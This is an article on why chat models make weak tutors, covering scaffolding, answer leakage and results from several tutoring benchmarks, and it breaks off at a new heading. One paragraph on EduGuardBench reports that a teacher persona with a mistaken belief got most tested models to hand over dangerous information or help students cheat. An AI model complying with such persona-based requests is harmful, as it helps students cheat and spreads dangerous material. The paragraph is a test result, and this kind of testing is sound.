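# Chat models as tutors: why they give away answers and struggle to guide students over many turns

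## What a tutor has to do that a chat assistant does not

Tutoring is teaching one student at a time, mostly by talking through problems that the student is working on. Many students now take those problems to a general-purpose chat model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is a large language model trained to answer requests of any kind. An assistant has helped with a problem if the user ends up with a correct answer, whereas a tutor has helped if the student can later solve a similar problem alone. Giving the student the correct answer too early can get in the way of that.

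Suppose a student trying to solve 3x + 5 = 20 writes that they are stuck. One possible reply is the full solution: subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide both sides by 3 to get x = 5. This reply is correct and clear, and it is the best one for someone who only needs the number, but it leaves the student with nothing to do except read it.

Another reply does the algebra for the student, though it looks more like teaching because it ends with a question and doesn't give the value of x: "Here's a hint. Take 5 away from both sides, which leaves 3x = 15. What is 15 divided by 3?" Solving this equation takes two decisions, to get rid of the 5 and then to undo the multiplication by 3, and the tutor has made both. The student only has to recall a times-table fact they probably learned years ago.

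Or the tutor could write, "You want x by itself on one side. What could you do to both sides to get closer to that?" Now the student has to choose a step. They might divide by 3 first, forget to divide the 5 too, and get x + 5 = 20/3. That mistake is useful because it shows the tutor what this student misunderstands, which neither the full solution nor the "hint" would have revealed.

### Scaffolding, answer leakage and over-help

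The open question about what to do to both sides is a small example of scaffolding, which is help that fits what the student can do now and that the tutor withdraws as the student improves. Psychologists introduced the metaphor in 1976, in a study of how an adult helped children aged three to five build a wooden structure that was too hard for them to build alone. The adult could keep the child interested, point out important features or reduce the number of choices, but the child did most of the building.

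Scaffolding differs from other help because the tutor keeps checking what the student can do and adjusts the amount of help to match. The tutor also plans to withdraw the help over time, which teachers call fading. A calculator is not a scaffold, because its help with a problem like 15 ÷ 3 never fades. If the student solves 3x + 5 = 20 with one nudge, the tutor should give less help or none on the next equation, such as 4x + 7 = 31. A tutor who asks the same leading question for ten equations in a row is no longer scaffolding, even if the question was a good one at first.

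*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared four existing schemes for evaluating AI tutors and found that they agree on what scaffolding looks like in a chat. The tutor does not reveal the answer, addresses the student's specific mistake, asks guiding questions, gives minimal hints instead of full explanations and keeps the conversation on the problem. A reader can look for all of these in the tutor's messages. Fading is missing from the list and is harder to spot, since it may only show up over several problems.

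The problem with the "hint" is answer leakage. A tutor leaks when it states the answer or a decisive step, or when it narrows the task until the student has nothing left to work out. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) defines leakage in almost these terms. The hint leaks in two ways under this definition, because it contains the decisive calculation, 3x = 15, and leaves the student no choice to make. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), which is about training tutoring models, uses a similar definition, in which a tutor hands over the solution if it gives it word for word or reduces "the remaining work to a triviality". A tutor can therefore leak without stating the answer, and a program that searched its messages for "x = 5" would not flag the hint.

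Kadir adds the condition that nobody has authorised the disclosure. If the teacher has decided that this student should now see a worked solution, the same text is not a leak. Whether a message leaks therefore depends on its wording, when it comes, and what the student is supposed to be doing at that point.

Over-help is a broader failing, in which the tutor gives more help than the student needs at that moment, whether or not it reveals the final answer. Suppose the student has reached 3x = 15 and pauses. "Now divide both sides by 3" is over-help if they were about to do it anyway, but may be right if they have been looking at the line for five minutes. A tutor can also over-help without leaking anything, for instance by explaining what an equation is to someone who only made a mistake in the subtraction. To judge over-help, an observer has to estimate what the student could have done unaided,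 and a transcript often gives little evidence of that.

Good tutors sometimes push for rigour by asking a student who is ready for it to justify, generalise or think harder. Once the student has found x = 5, for example, the tutor might ask why subtracting first was convenient, or whether dividing first could also have worked. A chat assistant would stop once the student had the answer.

### How much help is enough

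In 2007, Koedinger and Aleven, who study computer tutors, named the underlying problem the assistance dilemma. As Macina and colleagues put it, a student who gets too little help struggles, and one who gets too much learns nothing because the tutor did the work. Many computer tutors from before chat models handle this with a hint button. The first press brings a vague hint, later presses bring more specific ones, and the last hint contains the solution. For 3x + 5 = 20, the hints might start with "What is happening to x here?", go on to "Deal with the 5 first" and finish with the subtraction written out. Students soon learned to keep pressing until they reached the last hint. Neagu and colleagues describe this "gaming" of older systems as a forerunner of what students now do with chatbots.

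The case for holding back help rests largely on the idea of productive struggle. On this account, learning involves impasses, where the student cannot get further without outside help. If the tutor waits before stepping in, the student may recall what they already know, try it and see where it fails, which can be useful even if they don't reach the answer. But the struggle can also just be miserable, and Neagu and colleagues point out that withholding help risks frustrating students, who then look for a way around the tutor.

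Evidence against showing students everything goes back at least to a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton, recounted in VanLehn (2007), of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the child to move forward. Three of the tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asking the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Three tutors and one puzzle are limited evidence, but what those tutors did is very close to sending a student the full solution and telling them to try it.

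A more general version of the idea comes from Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*. ICAP stands for interactive, constructive, active and passive, four ways in which a student can engage with material:

- Passive students take the material in and do nothing else that anyone can see, such as reading a solution.
- Active students handle the material without adding to it. They underline, copy out a step or pick an option from a menu.
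- Constructive students produce something that goes beyond what they were given, such as an explanation in their own words, a prediction or a reason for a step.
- Interactive students do this in a conversation with frequent turns, where the partner also contributes ideas. The partner can be a computer.

Chi and Wylie hypothesize that students learn more as their engagement moves from passive to active to constructive to interactive. Roughly, students learn more from what they produce than from what they read. Reading the full solution to the equation is passive. Answering "5" to "What is 15 divided by 3?" is active at best, since Chi and Wylie class algebra as active when the student only applies a formula. They treat a yes or no to a tutor's question the same way, so a chat can go back and forth many times without the student constructing anything. Choosing what to do to both sides and explaining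 why can be constructive, if the student works it out rather than guessing.

The strongest test that Chi and Wylie report compared all four modes in a lesson on materials science. One group read a text, another read it and highlighted sentences, a third interpreted a graph containing the same information, and a fourth interpreted that graph with a partner. Learning rose by about 8 to 10% from each mode to the next. These gains may not be due to mode alone, because the constructive and interactive groups worked from a graph and the other two from a text. An experiment on evolutionary biology fits the same ordering. Students who explained the material did better than those who summarised it, who did better than those who only listened. This held on near-transfer tests, which pose new problems that need the same method, and on a test of more distant transfer.

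In *Questioning central assumptions of the ICAP framework*, Thurn, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2023) dispute the ranking. They note that Chi and Wylie chose studies that favoured the framework, and that an earlier experiment with 42 engineering students found a negligible difference between interactive and constructive work. In the four-way experiment, the passive group had to read the text aloud, which prevented normal reading habits such as going back over a hard passage. Thurn and colleagues also object to judging thought by visible behaviour, because students can think hard while only listening, or copy without thinking at all.

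Thurn and colleagues' most telling evidence for tutoring comes from a series of studies of sixth-graders learning algebra. Direct instruction, in which the teacher explained and students worked out less for themselves, produced better results than carefully designed materials for learning alone. They connect this to the well-established principle that novices in particular benefit from stronger guidance. The finding rules out "never tell" as the standard of good tutoring, but it doesn't justify giving every stuck student a full solution, because well-planned direct teaching is very different from handing over the answer to the problem a student is working on.

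Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 does not know that they can do the same thing to both sides. Asking what they could do to both sides won't help, even if the tutor asks again more warmly. The student needs an explanation. The tutor could work through a different equation in full, such as 2x + 3 = 11, explain each step, and then return to the original. The student would then have seen the whole method and would still have their own problem to solve. Withholding all help from this student is a mistake, as is giving the full solution to a student who has almost found it.

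### How developers make a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably respond to requests. Given a question from a maths worksheet, it may well produce the next question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of requests with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Next, people compare different responses to the same request, and developers train the model towards the kind that people prefer, usually with the help of a second model that has learned to predict those choices. Developers also give recent models a lot of practice on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, and reward correct answers. Little in this process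 rewards a model for asking a question whose value only becomes clear several messages later.

A school or company that wants a tutor rarely repeats any of this training. It takes a finished chat model and writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. A short one might read, "You are a patient tutor. Guide the student one step at a time and do not give away the answer." Students normally do not see it. The model processes the prompt along with everything that it and the student have written so far. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, so the tendencies that the model picked up in training remain.

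### Three separate abilities

There are three different requirements in that short prompt. One is patience, which means keeping a teacher's manner by using the right tone, encouraging the student, asking questions and staying in the role. A chat model can do all of this without knowing where the student is stuck, and it can still give too much away, as in the "hint" that revealed 3x = 15.

To guide a student one step at a time, a tutor has to work out from a few words what the student understands, choose a next step that is achievable but still useful, wait for the student to try it, and then respond to what they wrote. For the student who arrived at x + 5 = 20/3, the tutor has to notice that they didn't divide the 5, and help them notice it too.

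A tutor has to withhold the answer for the whole dialogue, even when the student says that they are tired, that their teacher allows it, or simply "just tell me". Giving the solution in the twelfth message undoes most of the benefit of withholding it in the first eleven. Several hints that are harmless individually can also add up to the full solution.

These abilities are worth treating separately because a model can have any of them without the others. A model that explains every step clearly but also supplies every step itself isn't guiding the student. Another model might have a tutor's kind manner and restraint, refusing to reveal x for twenty messages, but ask questions that leave the student no closer to solving 3x + 5 = 20.

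## Sounding like a teacher and guiding a student

In *A Three-Phases SFT Hybrid Model Integrated Strong Prior Module*, Chen, Liu and Duan (2024) made an early attempt to test these abilities separately. They worked for a Beijing company and were building their own tutor. Writing as a student, they first asked ChatGPT to play a tutor, guide them step by step and not give the answer directly. Then they asked for a bubble sort in Python, a beginner's program that sorts a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. ChatGPT replied "of course!", described the algorithm in a sentence and wrote out the whole program.

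Chen, Liu and Duan wanted the model to split the task into parts and let the student write each one. The parts would be things a beginner has to learn anyway, such as defining a function, writing a loop and comparing two items with an "if". Students usually get replies much closer to ChatGPT's. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 replies from language models to 203 students in a university AI course and classed more than 95% as explaining or solving.

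For their main test, Chen, Liu and Duan gave every model the same system prompt. It cast the model as "a patient and cautious tutor" who should help users solve problems themselves, one step at a time, and never reveal the final result. They judged each model on three criteria:

- Tutor style means that the model has a teacher's tone and keeps to the role over several turns.
- Guided output means that it leads the user to the result gradually instead of delivering everything at once.
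- Not revealing the answer means that it never writes out the code or the result, even late in a long conversation.

Of the 19 models in the paper's table, five failed all three criteria, and four of those five were specialised in writing code. Eleven met only the style criterion, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and two models built for education, EduChat and IBL-Tutoring. GPT-4 and Claude 2 also met the guidance criterion, but they gave the answer away once a conversation got long enough. Only the paper's own model met all three criteria.

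That model started as a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The researchers fine-tuned it, or trained it further on chosen examples, in three rounds. The first round used textbooks and code, and the second used school material and samples of how teachers talk. For the third, they split full answers into steps and spread the steps over several messages. They also added a program that divides a coding task into subtasks, and a filter that suppresses output at odds with the tutor role.

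### How far to trust the 2024 result

Chen, Liu and Duan give only a tick or a cross for each ability, so readers can't tell how close a model came to passing. They don't say how many conversations they held, how long these were, which problems they used or who did the judging, so nobody could repeat the test from their description. They mention no independent raters, and they were comparing their own system with its competitors.

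A second table makes the crosses even harder to interpret. It shows how the system scored when they removed its parts one at a time. The complete system scores 100% for "tutoring ability", but they don't explain what it is a percentage of. Without the filter it scores 98%, which they mark with a cross. If they held GPT-4 to the same standard, its cross for revealing answers could mean it failed in one conversation out of fifty, or in all of them. Removing the filter lowered the score by only two points, so the filter seems to have done little, although they credit it and the other added components with preventing the late leaks they saw in GPT-4.

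Another problem is that a model can meet the guidance criterion by handing over a finished solution one piece per message, which is roughly what the third round of training taught their model to do. A student could type "next" five times and get the whole bubble sort without writing a line of it. None of the three criteria checks whether the tutor responds to what the student did.

I would therefore put little weight on where any particular model landed in the table.

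The broader observation, that models pick up a teacher's manner well before they can guide, has since had better tests.

### Manner and hints in CSTutorBench

*CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, July 2026) reports much fuller results for 11 models of 4 to 120 billion parameters, most of them small enough for a school to consider running itself. The imagined students are middle schoolers who drag blocks together to program a virtual robot that collects rubbish from a coral reef. Lane and Kageler wrote 17 questions based on mistakes they had seen students make. Claude Sonnet 4 first scored each reply from 0 to 2 on eight criteria, and a person then reviewed every score.

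In eight of the questions the student has a bug, and the model should hint at the fix without giving it away. In six others the student has already tried to fix the bug alone. One of these students used a loop that repeats 10 times, then one that repeats 100 times, and still can't see why the robot keeps stopping. The student has probably noticed that the loop runs out, but hasn't thought of a loop that never ends. A tutor could ask what changed between the two attempts. A tutor who only said "check your loop" would ignore what the student has already worked out.

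The table gives four of the criteria, as percentages of the available points, with the models in order of their overall score.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tone | Hints without solving | Builds on earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 97 | 94 | 81 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 100 | 88 | 69 | 67 |
| Qwen3.6 (35B) | 100 | 91 | 69 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 100 | 82 | 69 | 50 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | 100 | 74 | 81 | 25 |
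| Gemma 4 E4B (4B) | 94 | 91 | 75 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 100 | 91 | 81 | 50 |
| gpt-oss (20B) | 97 | 71 | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 100 | 74 | 44 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 100 | 79 | 56 | 8 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 100 | 50 | 6 | 17 |

Every model used words that a middle-school student would know, and nine of the 11 scored 74% or more for tone. Scores in the other two columns varied much more. OpenAI's gpt-oss had a fairly good tone, but it earned one point out of 16 for hinting because it kept completing the next step for the student. Nemotron was as good as any model at holding back the solution but poor at using what the student had tried. The smaller Gemma 3 was friendly enough, but it scored only 21% on a further criterion, whether the student would know what to look at or try next.

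Lane and Kageler write that models almost universally failed on the deeper teaching criteria. That is too strong for hinting, where seven of the 11 models scored at least 69%. It is more accurate for the use of earlier attempts, where the best score was 67% and most models scored 50% or below.

These results come from the second of two system prompts. The first had about 50 words of teaching instructions. The second had about 400, directing the model to acknowledge what already works, guide the student towards discovering the fix and recognise progress across attempts. Ten of the 11 models did better with it, by 11.2 percentage points on average. Tone improved by 18.7%, and the group of criteria that includes hinting and using earlier attempts improved by 17.9%. Detailed instructions can evidently change more than a model's tone, but how much more is uncertain because Lane and Kageler wrote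 the second prompt after seeing what went wrong on these same 17 questions.

The benchmark is also small and involved no real students. Each model answered each question once, and the column on earlier attempts is based on six questions. Because the test ends after a single reply, before any student response, a good score is evidence only of a good first reply.

### Size and specialisation

Chen, Liu and Duan attribute GPT-4's ability to guide students mainly to its enormous size and training data. In CSTutorBench, however, size was a poor predictor of score. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, scored 79% overall, while Nemotron, with 120 billion, scored 73%. This shows that a model doesn't have to be giant to give a decent hint. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because different developers trained the two models differently, and small models have improved a great deal since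 2024.

The 2024 paper's idea that special training could turn a mid-sized model into a good tutor has better support. Macina and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model that matches Claude Opus 4.8 on TutorMoments, a tutoring benchmark. They used a different method, in which the model practises on a simulated student. Their result doesn't show that the 2024 system itself works well, and none of the later benchmarks discussed here include that system.

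Being good at solving problems evidently doesn't make a model good at helping students solve them. The code model Qwen3-Coder scored 52% overall in CSTutorBench, against 78% and 79% for the two general-purpose Qwen models, even though the subject was programming. It tended to write long replies formatted for software developers. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver to Tutor*, found a similar gap in school mathematics. They cut off tutoring dialogues just before the tutor's turn, had models write the next message, and used an LLM judge to compare it with a reference reply. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B won 58.3% of these comparisons on average, and the version tuned for mathematics won 30.8%.

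### Choosing a good reply from a list

*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how faithfully 14 models play a teacher. Each of its 2,636 questions describes a situation with a student and offers several possible replies, and the model has to select all the good ones. It gets one point for exactly the right set, half a point if it misses some good replies but picks no bad one, and nothing if it picks any bad one. The average, called the role-playing fidelity score, ranged from 0.56 for Qwen2.5-72B to 0.77 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

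Each bad reply has one of three faults, which the researchers took from a 1991 study of what college students dislike in their teachers. In one example, a student wonders whether five pigeons can be shared equally between two coops, and suggests putting two in each and leaving the fifth outside. An incompetent teacher calls this completely correct. An indolent teacher says the problem is complicated and the student will understand it when older. An offensive teacher sarcastically calls the student a genius.

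The bad replies that models picked were most often incompetent. This fits the pattern in CSTutorBench, since incompetence is mostly a fault of substance, while rudeness is a fault of manner. But about half of the incompetent replies contain a wrong answer, which may just be harder to spot than an insult. Models sometimes struggled with manner too. They made the most errors, 44.7%, on questions about emotional support, such as those about a student who is anxious before an exam. A warm tone isn't enough for these questions, because the teacher also has to work out what is troubling the student.

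Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a teacher persona could lead models to give harmful help. They wrote 801 prompts that give the model a teacher's identity and a mistaken belief, followed by a student's request that the belief seems to justify. Some requests are for dangerous information, and others are for a ghostwritten essay or answers during an exam. Five of the 14 models complied with more than 70% of the requests, and only one complied with fewer than 40%. Requests for help with cheating succeeded most often. A model can therefore play its assigned teacher convincingly and still serve the student badly if that teacher has bad judgement.

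For chat models, picking out a good reply is easier than writing one, and much easier than teaching well for a whole conversation. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TeachArena, a benchmark that measures both judgement and live tutoring. Seventeen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 117 tasks in which they had all the evidence about a student and had to decide what a teacher should do. They averaged 0.893 out of 1. The same models then tutored simulated students in 100 conversations and scored between 0.683 and 0.773.

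The two sets of scores use different criteria, so the drop alone doesn't prove that tutoring is harder for these models. The rankings are more informative, and they suggest that good judgement doesn't lead directly to good tutoring. The correlation between them was only 0.24, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-5.5 tied for fourth place on judgement and came 16th on tutoring, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came 15th on judgement and second on tutoring. Some of these differences in rank may be noise, because the tutoring scores are so close that a small difference can move a model several places.

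### What a tutor has to keep track of

A persona description describes how a model should behave towards students in general. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) includes two typical examples. The first persona uses "direct instruction" and explains the material clearly, while the second asks questions and works out the answers with the student. Either would suit many lessons, so neither can determine what the tutor should say next in a particular lesson.

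Take the student from the previous section who tried to solve 3x + 5 = 20 by dividing by 3 and got x + 5 = 20/3. To guide this student, a tutor needs to know at least three things:

- The goal is for the student to solve equations like this one alone.
- The steps left depend on the route. The student can go back and subtract 5 first, or repair the division to get x + 5/3 = 20/3 and continue from there.
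- The student has shown that they know to do something to both sides. They have also shown that they don't always divide every term. They haven't yet shown whether they can undo an addition.

A student's situation can change with their next message. The conversation usually contains the evidence, but a persona doesn't give the model a record of the student's progress, and the model has to work it out again at every turn.

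The same evidence can also mislead a tutor that looks only at results. In one TeachArena task, two students, Leo and Tom, both score 3 out of 10 in an algebra session. Leo has failed the same problem five times and doesn't change his work after opening a hint. Tom started at 0 out of 10, uses hints on his own and corrects himself. Chen and colleagues count it as right to intervene with Leo and to leave Tom with his difficult problems. A tutor with an encouraging manner but no record of how each student reached 3 would probably treat them alike.

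Computer tutors built before chat models keep such a record explicitly. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with one such tutor, Lynnette, while a parent helped. For each moment, Lynnette had stored the student's correct and incorrect steps, the suggested next step, the skills involved and any hints shown. Borchers and Shou put this into a prompt, along with a tutoring persona, and asked GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3 to suggest what the parent could say. Then they removed one kind of information at a time and measured whether the suggestions changed in meaning.

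Removing information from the prompt made a statistically significant difference in only one of 15 combinations of model and missing information, when the larger Llama 3 was no longer given the student's incorrect steps. With 15 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. The test may understate what the models can do, because the remaining information often overlaps with what is missing. For example, a model given the suggested next step may not need the hint. The models are also old by now. Still, the experiment suggests that putting facts about a student into a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model's advice will depend on them.

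*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) describes a similar gap in a simplified teaching task. The models were given an extra step in which they had to reason about the learner before choosing what to teach. They usually completed it as intended, but it did not reliably improve their choices and sometimes made them worse. Human teachers did benefit from this kind of help.

Developers of tutoring systems have focused more on how the tutor teaches than on tracking what the student knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of tutoring with language models. In 62 of them, the tutor had an explicit teaching policy, such as asking guiding questions. Only 20 included an explicit estimate of what the student knew, and in 14 of those the estimate affected what the tutor did next.

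## How tutoring by chat models is scored

Tests of tutoring differ in what the model sees, what it writes and who judges the teaching. In most tests, the model sees part of a tutoring conversation and writes the next message. In others, it talks to a simulated student, a language model playing the learner. These choices affect the result a good deal. For example, the "hint" that gives away 3x = 15 can pass some of these tests and fail others.

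### Rating the next reply

*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a benchmark built from 192 maths conversations that each stop just after the student has made a mistake or become confused. Human tutors were talking to real elementary pupils in 60 of the conversations and to a language model playing the student in the other 132. Seven language models each wrote the tutor's next message for every conversation. The benchmark also includes a reply from an expert human for each conversation and one from a novice for each of the 60 with real pupils, making 1,596 replies in all.

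Four trained raters then judged every reply on eight dimensions: whether it recognises the mistake, points to where it is, reveals the final answer, gives correct guidance, makes clear what to do next, fits what the student said earlier, sounds encouraging and sounds human. For each dimension, raters picked one of three labels, such as "yes", "to some extent" or "no". A tutor's score on a dimension is the percentage of its replies that got the best label. The table gives scores on five of the eight dimensions for some of the tutors.

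| Tutor | Recognises the mistake | Keeps back the final answer | Gives guidance | Makes the next step clear | Encouraging tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 76 | 91 | 67 | 76 | 92 |
| Novice human | 43 | 80 | 12 | 2 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 53 | 76 | 46 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 94 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85 | 95 | 59 | 61 | 55 |

The novices' results show why a tutor shouldn't be scored only on withholding the answer. They withheld it in 80% of their replies, but only one reply in 60 made clear what the student should do next. Many were comments like "this is a good try". GPT-4 recognised nearly every mistake, but it gave the final answer 47% of the time. Most models did well on tone in CSTutorBench, but tone scores were low in this study because Maurya and colleagues counted only encouragement as good. Most of the models' replies were neutral, and none was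 offensive.

MRBench has a large gap in how it measures answer leakage because its raters looked only for the final answer, so the 3x = 15 "hint" would pass. The raters had postgraduate degrees in computer science but didn't need teaching experience. Maurya and colleagues argue that this background is enough to judge a reply as a student would, but a student may not notice when a tutor has done the important step for them.

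Every new model needs new ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, from the group that later wrote *The Assistance Dilemma*, therefore automated the scoring. Their benchmark has seven tasks. In five of them a program can compare the model's output with a reference:

- solve a word problem
- break a solution into guiding questions
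- decide whether a student's solution is correct
- find the first wrong step
- reach the right answer after reading a student's wrong one

In the other two tasks, the model writes the tutor's next message, first with a short prompt and then with detailed teaching instructions. There is no single correct reply, so Macina and colleagues trained a reward model, a small language model that scores the quality of each reply. They trained it on pairs of replies to the same conversation, one better than the other. The better reply might meet more of MRBench's criteria or ask a guiding question, while the worse one might contain part of the solution.

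The reward model gives the better reply a score a and the worse one a score b, and estimates the probability that the first is better as 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). When a is 2 points higher than b, this probability is 0.88. When a is 2 points lower, it is 0.12, and training then changes the model's parameters to raise a and lower b. Macina and colleagues tested the trained reward model on 482 examples in which an expert had improved a novice tutor's message, and it scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. A chat model is scored by its win rate, the percentage of its replies that the reward model scores above a human teacher's reply to the same student.

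Macina and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between solving problems and teaching. Their best evidence is a pair of related models. Qwen2.5-Math, built for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of only 6%. SocraticLM, a tutoring model made from it, solved 73% but had a win rate of 39%. The other models fit a trade-off much less well. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% and had a win rate of 63%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B solved 60% and had a win rate of 64%. LearnLM, Google's model for education, solved the most problems, 94%, and also had a win rate of 64%. Specialized training can evidently improve one skill while weakening the other, but a model that solves problems well can also tutor well.

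The reward model also scores questions high and pieces of the solution low regardless of the student, which is wrong when a student first needs an explanation. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when its prompt listed behaviours such as nudging students and asking guiding questions, so a model can gain a lot by adopting the style that the reward model scores highly.

### Checklists written by experts

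A checklist made for one student can be more flexible. Scale Labs' *TutorBench* has 1,490 items in six science and maths subjects, each with its own list of 3 to 39 criteria, for a total of 15,220. In some items, the model has to explain something again to a student who didn't follow the first explanation. In others, it has to assess a student's solution or give a hint to a student who is partway through a problem. More than half of the items include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. The model writes one reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 marks it as passing or failing each criterion.

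In *TutorBench*, Scale's article introducing the benchmark, Siegel (2025) reports that human experts wrote an ideal reply to each item before drawing up the scoring criteria. The most important criteria are worth 5 points and the others 1. A reply loses 5 points for a serious failure, such as giving the final answer to a student who asked for a hint.

Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 writes 3x = 25 and asks for a hint. Reply A reads, "Starting with the 5 was a good idea. Look again at the right-hand side, though, because you've added 5 there. The 5 on the left is being added to 3x. What would undo that?" Reply B reads, "Good idea to start with the 5, but you added it instead of subtracting. It should be 3x = 15, so x = 5." The checklist below is invented, but it uses TutorBench's weights.

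| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the student added 5 | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks a question that helps the student correct this | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recognises that it made sense to start with the 5 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses no more than three sentences | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| States the value of x | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | | 11 | 2 |

If the score is the points earned divided by the 12 available, reply A gets 92% and reply B gets 17%. Without the penalty, B would get 58% even though it leaves the student nothing to do.

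Suppose reply B had stopped at 3x = 15 and asked, "What is 15 divided by 3?" It would avoid the penalty, and a generous judge might also give it 5 points for the question, bringing its score to a perfect 12. An expert could prevent this by adding a criterion against giving the corrected equation. Whether TutorBench catches such a leak depends on whether the expert thought of it when writing the list.

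Muse Spark leads the TutorBench leaderboard with 68.6%, 12 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro. The next models are close together, and newer ones aren't reliably better. Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025 version) scores 55.7%, compared with 53.0% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, and GPT-5 scores 55.3%, compared with 53.5% for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 53.7% with extended thinking, and GPT-4o is last with 36.1%. There are no scores yet for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or anything more recent.

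Scale removed easy items by keeping only those on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%, so a score of 55% doesn't mean that a model gets nearly half of ordinary tutoring wrong. The differences between skills are more useful. In Scale's original test, 16 models averaged 53.4% on identifying which of a student's steps were right or wrong, but only 37.4% on offering examples, analogies and alternative solutions.

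### Why one good reply isn't enough

Like CSTutorBench, these tests all end after one message from the model, so a question that would have helped the student and one that would have confused them can get the same score. In MRBench and MathTutorBench, a human wrote all of the tutor's earlier messages, whereas a chat model in real use has to continue from its own. If it misread the student in its second message, its third may build on that mistake.

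Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. If a tutor withholds the answer in 95% of its messages, and each message is independent of the others, it has a 54% chance (0.95^12) of getting through 12 messages without revealing the answer. Real failures aren't independent, because a model that has resisted one plea may be more or less likely to resist the next. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower, and testing single replies can't show which.

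MathTutorBench provides some evidence that a longer conversation makes it harder for a model to write even the next reply well. Macina and colleagues put conversations with more than four messages in a separate set. The three Llama models won 61% to 64% of comparisons on the shorter conversations and 45% to 49% on the longer ones. LearnLM won 64% on the shorter conversations and 66% on the longer ones. The two sets contain different students and problems, so length may not explain the whole drop. No conversation in either set has more than ten turns.

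### Testing a simulated student before and after

If the aim of tutoring is that the student can do more afterwards, the obvious test is to teach someone and see. Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, did this with a simulated student, Llama 3.1 70B, and 14 models as teachers. For each of 1,498 questions, most of them at university level, they followed the same steps:

1. The student answers a multiple-choice question and writes out its reasoning.
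2. The teacher receives the question, the student's reasoning and whether the answer was right, but not the answer options.
3. The two exchange short messages for five rounds.
4. The student answers the same question again, with the conversation in front of it.

The learning gain is the student's accuracy at the end minus its accuracy at the start. Llama 3.1 70B produced the largest gain, 11.0 percentage points, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro with 7.5. On a subset of 198 very hard science questions, Llama raised the student's accuracy from 47.0% to 59.6%. Shi and colleagues also report the ratio of answers that got worse to answers that got better, which implies that about 34 answers went from wrong to right and about 9 from right to wrong.

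Shi and colleagues hid the multiple-choice options from the teacher so that it couldn't just give the answer. The teacher can't write "choose B", but it can still solve the problem and state the result in words. The student also answers the same question twice, so a gain doesn't show that the student would do better on a near-transfer test.

It is also strange that the best teacher was the same model as the student, and so had no knowledge the student lacked. Some of the gain may have come from the student having a second attempt and more text to reason with, but that can't explain all of it, because the same student gained only 4.6 points on the science questions with a weaker teacher, Mistral Nemo.

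*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) never shows the teacher the question, so the teacher can't give away the answer. The teacher gets a list of topics from the syllabus for the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and teaches them for up to 30 turns. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers a real exam question on those topics. This is much closer to what a tutor is for. However, Li and colleagues instruct the student to listen carefully and join in, and real students are often less cooperative.

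In maths, the student answered 60.5% of questions correctly without help. Its score rose to 64.9% when its prompt only listed the topics, and to 68.2% after lessons from the best teacher, Qwen3-235B. So 4.4 points of the total 7.6-point gain required no teaching. With the weakest teachers, one of which was the student's own model, it scored 66.5%. The 1.6-point range between teachers, on 166 questions, is weak evidence for the large differences between models that Li and colleagues describe.

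After lessons from GPT-5, the student's score fell from 71.9% to 68.9% in physics and from 72.2% to 66.5% in chemistry. Li and colleagues think this happened because problems in these subjects require students to apply ideas to complicated situations, which is hard to teach. They may be right, but the list of topics alone had lowered the scores to 66.7% and 67.0%. Reading such a list wouldn't normally make a human student worse at physics, so the fall may have more to do with how a small language model handles extra text than with teaching.

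### Checking rules turn by turn

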